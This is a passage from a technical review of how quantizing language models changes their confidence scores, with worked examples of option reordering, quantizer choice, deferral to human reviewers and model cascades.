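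Reordering the options worked much better. The 8-bit copy answered each question again with every option moved by one position, and its confidence score was based on the probability it then gave to its original answer. AUROC rose to 0.732 for Qwen3-0.6B and from 0.767 to 0.809 for Qwen3-1.7B. When this score determined which half of the questions the smaller model answered, its accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 62.3% using entropy.

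Reordering the options reveals answers that depend on an option's position. The smaller model gave a wrong answer to a question about developed countries with a confidence of 0.97. The 6-bit copy gave that answer 0.96, too small a drop to flag the error, but the 8-bit copy gave it only 0.29 once the options had moved. Reordering can also cause false alarms, as in a question about milk and cereal where the probability of the correct answer dropped from 0.83 to 0.30.

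The size of the drop matters more than whether the answer changes. A score that recorded only whether the smaller model's answer changed had an AUROC of 0.657, lower than entropy's. Three extra orders were hardly better than one for detecting errors, though averaging all four readings raised accuracy from 49.5% to 55.4%.

Khan and Allan Kevin T did not reorder the options for a lower-precision copy. Reordering might help such a copy more, since 4-bit rounding made Qwen3-0.6B choose option A on most questions. The method has no direct equivalent for free-text answers.

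### Choosing a quantizer that does less damage

The simplest way to prevent the problem is to quantize to 8 bits, which barely reduced the image models' coverage but takes about twice the memory of 4 bits.

At lower bit widths, data-aware MBQ preserved more of the models' coverage at 1% risk than data-free HQQ did. The difference was less than two points at 4 bits, but at 3 bits it was 7 points for Idefics3 and 16 for Qwen2-VL. The two methods differ in more than their use of data, so that may not explain the whole gap.

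The results for text do not favour data-aware methods so clearly. In 13 of 24 comparisons by Zhong and colleagues, data-aware GPTQ increased the error measures more than data-free bitsandbytes did, and its largest increases were much larger than those of bitsandbytes. The comparisons used ready-made models from different publishers. Judging by the file names, the bitsandbytes version of Qwen came from the base model and the other versions from the instruction-tuned one, so the Qwen comparisons are particularly doubtful.

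Yang and colleagues quantized models themselves and compared their answers with those of the full-precision versions on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The answers matched on 86.4% of questions with bitsandbytes and on 81.8 to 83.6% with the ten GPTQ recipes in their detailed comparison.

If the method is data-aware, the operator can choose sample text that resembles the decisions to preserve. Yang and colleagues developed a recipe for this, Doubt-Preserving Quantization. The full-precision model first answers a pool of questions, and each question receives a doubt score,

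b = 1 − (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two options. A question with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 has a doubt score of 0.96, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 has a score of 0.10. In the version that best preserved decisions about answerability, 96 of the 128 samples were the questions with the most doubt and 32 were more general text.

With this mixture, the quantized models agreed with full precision on 85.0% of the SQuAD 2.0 decisions about whether a passage contains the answer, compared with 74.5% with Wikipedia text. But the same mixture had the lowest agreement of the ten GPTQ recipes on the multiple-choice benchmarks. With AWQ, Wikipedia text gave better accuracy and a lower ECE on SQuAD 2.0 than the mixture did. Agreement with full precision does not measure whether the original decisions were right, so it is mainly useful to an operator who has already tested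 the full-precision system and wants to keep its behaviour.

### Labels, running costs and access

The repairs differ in what they require and what they can fix. Compute is given relative to answering the question once, and the label counts exclude the labels the operator needs to set a threshold.

| Repair | What it can improve | Labelled data | Extra work per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
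| Logistic or isotonic map | Level | Hundreds of answers for logistic, more for isotonic | Almost none | Confidence score |
| Temperature on decision tokens | Level, and rarely the ranking | Enough to fit one number | Almost none | Logits of those tokens |
| Soft prompt | Level, perhaps ranking | Up to 8,000 questions | 256 more input tokens, and a second pass if used only for rating | Embeddings, and gradients during training |
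| Selector for image questions | Level and ranking | Part of the VQAv2 validation set | A small network | Internal activations and token probabilities |
| Estimator for text | Level and ranking | 2,000 questions, plus 500 for recalibration | Another pass through the model | Weights, to train the add-on |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | Ranking, very slightly | None | A pass that reads 76% as much weight data | Weights and option probabilities |
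| Reordered options | Ranking | None | One full pass | Option probabilities |
| Data-aware quantization | Prevents some damage to both | Usually none, but about 128 text samples | None | Full-precision weights |

Soft prompts also take considerable time to train. Zhong and colleagues made 50 passes through the training data at four to six examples per second. With 8,000 examples, that would take 19 to 28 hours on the high-end graphics card they used.

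A user who sees only a model's text can recalibrate its stated confidence, but cannot train a soft prompt or a Selector on its internal activations. An operator with full access can combine repairs, but the gains from rescaling and from changing the model are not always additive, as *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports for Llama-3.3-70B.

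The operator also has to reset the threshold after any repair that changes the scores. If the limit on risk is strict, this may take more new labels than the recalibration did.

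## Deferring to human reviewers or a larger model

When a system defers, its total errors include the reviewers' mistakes as well as the model's. Quantization can change how many questions reach the reviewers, or which ones.

### Workload and errors in the 1,000-question example

In the example of 1,000 questions with a threshold of 0.75, the full-precision model answers 700 and gets 80 wrong. If reviewers answer the other 300 and get 10% wrong, they add 30 errors, for a total of 110. The table applies the same reviewer error rate after each kind of change. The model's overall accuracy is 78.5% in every row.

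| Model | Answered by the model | Model's errors | Sent to reviewers | Reviewers' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 700 | 80 | 300 | 30 | 110 |
| Even fall, old threshold | 400 | 20 | 600 | 60 | 80 |
| Even fall, new threshold | 700 | 80 | 300 | 30 | 110 |
| Reordering | 700 | 140 | 300 | 30 | 170 |
| Flips | 700 | 110 | 300 | 30 | 140 |

Suppose quantization lowers confidence evenly and the operator keeps the old threshold, so the review queue doubles from 300 to 600 questions. The model would get 20% of the extra 300 wrong and reviewers only 10%, so the change removes 30 errors. Each avoided error takes ten more reviews, so the change is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth more than ten reviews. The benefit also depends on reviewers staying accurate with twice the work. The model makes 20 errors on the questions it still answers, so if reviewers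 err on a share q of their cases, the total is 20 + 600q. This exceeds the original total of 110 errors once q is above 15%.

Reordering raises the total to 170 and leaves the workload at 300. Reviewers would also agree with the model more often, which an operator could mistake for an improvement. At full precision, the model is wrong on 135 of the 300 deferred questions (45%). After the reordering, it is wrong on only 75 (25%), because many of the wrong answers now pass the threshold. Checking a random sample of the answers that passed is more reliable, because 200 of them would contain about 40 mistakes, compared with 23 before.

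An operator whose staff can review only 300 questions would send them the 300 with the lowest confidence instead of using a fixed threshold. This returns the number of errors to the original 110 if quantization lowered confidence evenly, but makes no difference if it reordered the questions by confidence or flipped answers. The fixed queue keeps reviewers from being overloaded, but it doesn't protect users when quantization makes the ranking worse.

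A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed by 0.3 points in accuracy. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review on 39.2% of cases and the other on 29.6%.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains a system to account for the reviewer's accuracy, which a confidence threshold does not do. In the basic version, the system defers when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes this version and then extends it.

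If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the full-precision model in the example should answer only its top group, where it is right 95% of the time, and defer the other 600 questions. This gives 80 errors, the same result that the even fall produced by accident. Like the cost rule, deferring by comparing confidence with reviewer accuracy requires calibrated confidence. The even fall lowers the top group's confidence to 0.85, so a system that compared this raw number with 0.90 would defer all 1,000 questions. The reviewers would then do 400 more reviews than under the best policy and make 100 errors, 20 more than that policy gives.

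Reviewers' accuracy also changes over time. Mou and colleagues give the system a running record of whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a reviewer whose accuracy first rises and then falls as they handle more cases, and train the system to keep deferrals within a set limit. Both methods beat versions that treat the reviewer as constant, but both studies used simulated reviewers.

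A long queue is a reason to defer less. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, assume that experts are always right but that waiting cases cost money. If an error costs e and one more deferral costs M, including the delay it causes for later cases, the system should defer when the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

1 − M/e.

With no queue, this is the usual rule for setting a threshold from costs. If e = 10 and M = 1, the system defers groups with accuracy below 90%, which are the two lower groups in the example. If a backlog raises M to 3, the threshold drops to 70%, and only the bottom group goes to the experts.

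The method of Saketos and colleagues estimates accuracy at each confidence level from the experts' answers, so it needs no separate labelled set. This could help after quantization, but only at confidence levels below the acceptance threshold, because the system gets no label for an answer it accepts. If the operator kept the records from before quantization, the system would keep accepting answers at confidence levels that had become unreliable. If the operator erased them, the system would defer heavily at first, because the method assumes low accuracy wherever it has few labels.

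Neither these studies nor the research on reviewers' accuracy compares a quantized model with the original, so it is unknown how much quantization changes a real review queue.

### Reviewers under load

Waiting time grows much faster than the number of deferred questions. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard result from queueing theory, in which the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. Suppose a team can review 750 questions in the time that the model receives 1,000. Deferring 600 of those 1,000 instead of 300 raises ρ from 0.4 to 0.8 and makes the average wait six times as long. If the team could review no more than 600 in that time, deferring 600 would make the backlog grow without limit.

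Reviewers can avoid a backlog by spending less time on each case. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the chance of missing an error after checking for a time r is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr),

where p₀ is the chance that the answer is wrong before any check, p∞ is the part that no amount of checking removes, and κ is the reviewer's skill. In the full-precision example, p₀ is 45%. If p∞ is 5%, a reviewer who reaches an error rate of 10% has cut the removable part to an eighth. After the even fall, p₀ is lower, at 32.5%, because the extra questions are easier. But if the team has the same hours for twice as many questions, each check takes half as long and the error rate rises to 14.7%. The total comes to 108 errors, so nearly all of the gain is gone.

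Studies of real reviewers give mixed results. In a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, cited by Mou and colleagues, specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. A loss of that size would more than cancel the benefit of the longer queue. Differences in routine practice are much smaller. For MRI and for CT scans of blood vessels, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* reports major discrepancies in 0.15% of daytime readings and 0.23% of overnight ones. In the emergency department described in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, supervisors corrected slightly fewer reports at night than by day, but the difference was not significant. Radiologists there also handled fewer reports per hour at night (20 against 26). All three studies compare times of day, which are only a rough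 proxy for queue length.

The mix of cases can affect reviewers' accuracy even when the workload is constant. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time when half the images were smooth, but 62% of the time when nine in ten were. Their accuracy did not decline over the session, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people distrust long runs of the same answer. Confidence thresholds can create such runs. On chest X-rays, using the highest class probability to decide which cases to defer sent 48% of the rare class to reviewers when the target was to defer 10% of all cases. If quantization lowers confidence more on one kind of case than on another, it could skew the mix of deferred cases further.

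Reviewers who see the model's answer tend to follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with 27 radiologists who believed an AI system was advising them. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced rated 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%, and the least experienced rated 20% correctly, down from 80%. Following the model is especially risky in a deferral queue, because its answers there are wrong much more often than usual.

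Time pressure seems to increase this reliance, but its effect on errors is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images and relied more on an AI's estimate when time was short. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in about 7% of cases with or without a time limit, but the resulting errors were larger with the limit. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people had 2, 5 or 10 seconds to compare two faces. After seeing a system's verdict, they changed their decision on 17.7% of the 2-second trials and 14.8% of the 10-second trials. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under time pressure, but the system made only two errors per condition.

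A system that defers could hide the model's answer until the reviewer has decided. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that this reduces overreliance. Hiding the answer would also keep a run of correct model answers from making the reviewer less careful. That is a risk after the reordering, when the model is right on 75% of the queue instead of 55%. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found hints of such an effect in people overseeing an AI agent. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

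### Routing to a larger model

Unlike human reviewers, a larger model is not affected by fatigue, but each call takes more computation, and the larger model may fail on the same questions as the small one. *Gatekeeper* (2025) calls this pairing a model cascade and lists excessive deferral as one way it can fail, where the large model receives requests the small one could have handled. This happens when quantization lowers the small model's confidence evenly but the deferral threshold stays the same.

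Khan and Allan Kevin T used 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B as the first model and Qwen3-1.7B as the second. The first answers 49.5% of their questions correctly, and the second answers 67.5%. They measured resource use by the amount of weight data the hardware reads, counting one pass through the small model as one unit and one pass through the larger model as 3.2. The table shows the pair's accuracy for each score used to choose which questions go to the second model.

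| Score | Extra cost of the score | Accuracy, 20% passed on | Accuracy, 50% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 53.0% | 58.4% |
| Entropy | 0 | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 54.7% | 61.5% |
| Reordered options | 1.00 | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Perfect choice | – | 69.5% | 76.5% |

Routing by entropy does little better than random routing when the small model sends 20% of the questions to the larger one. A good routing score has to identify questions that the small model gets wrong and the larger one gets right, but the small model's entropy doesn't measure whether the larger model will answer correctly. The perfect-choice figures imply that both models fail on 23.5% of the questions, which is nearly half of the questions the small model gets wrong.

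Reordering the options gives the best routing for a given share of questions, but entropy gives higher accuracy for the same total compute. Computing the reordering score for every question and passing 20% to the larger model takes 1.64 units of compute beyond the first pass. With the same compute, entropy can pass on 51% and reach 61.3% accuracy instead of 56.7%. In the equal-compute comparison with disagreement with the 6-bit copy, entropy reaches 59.3% instead of 54.7%. Most of this advantage comes from using the larger model more often, since passing on a random half of the questions gives 58.4%.

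Using only the larger model would be better still. When the small model passes 51% of the questions to the larger one, the cascade reads 2.64 units per question in total. A 6-bit copy of the larger model reads about 2.4 units per question and gets 67.6% right when it answers everything alone. The cascade reads more and makes more mistakes, at least for this pair, in which the larger model is only about three times the size of the small one.

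In translation, a model's own probabilities can be even less useful for routing. *Translate Smart, not Hard* (2025) paired models with 7 and 70 billion weights and found that routing texts by the small model's log-probabilities worked about as well as chance. When routing instead relied on a separate model trained to estimate translation quality, the pair matched the large model while using it for only 50 to 60% of the texts.

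Deferring more questions can also reduce accuracy if the second model is weaker. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that start with the strongest model. For three kinds of hallucination, accuracy peaked when that model passed on the least confident 20 to 30% of its cases. For another kind, passing on any cases made the results worse. If quantization lowers the first model's confidence, such a cascade could defer too many cases.

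### A larger quantized model in the same memory

An operator with limited memory can also choose between a small model at full precision and a larger quantized one. The layers that Khan and Allan Kevin T quantized hold 440 million weights in Qwen3-0.6B and 1,409 million in Qwen3-1.7B. These layers take up 880 megabytes in the smaller model at 16 bits per weight and 881 megabytes in the larger model at 5 effective bits per weight.

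| Model | Effective bits | Storage for these layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 880 MB | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5 | 881 MB | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.25 | 925 MB | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.25 | 1,101 MB | 67.6% |

The larger model is 11 points more accurate with the same amount of memory, and 5% more memory adds another 4 points. These memory figures exclude the embedding table, which stays at 16 bits and is bigger in the larger model, so the larger model needs somewhat more memory in total.

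Khan and Allan Kevin T did not report how well the larger model's confidence ranks its answers at 5 effective bits. At 8 bits, its confidence ranks answers better than the smaller model's does, and 85.5% of its most confident half are correct. Even if quantization to 5 bits had made its confidence useless, a random half of its answers would be about 60.8% correct. The smaller model's most confident half, measured at 8 bits, is only 62.3% correct, so the larger model would need very little ranking ability to do better at that coverage. Ranking matters more at a strict risk target, and which model would do better there is unknown.
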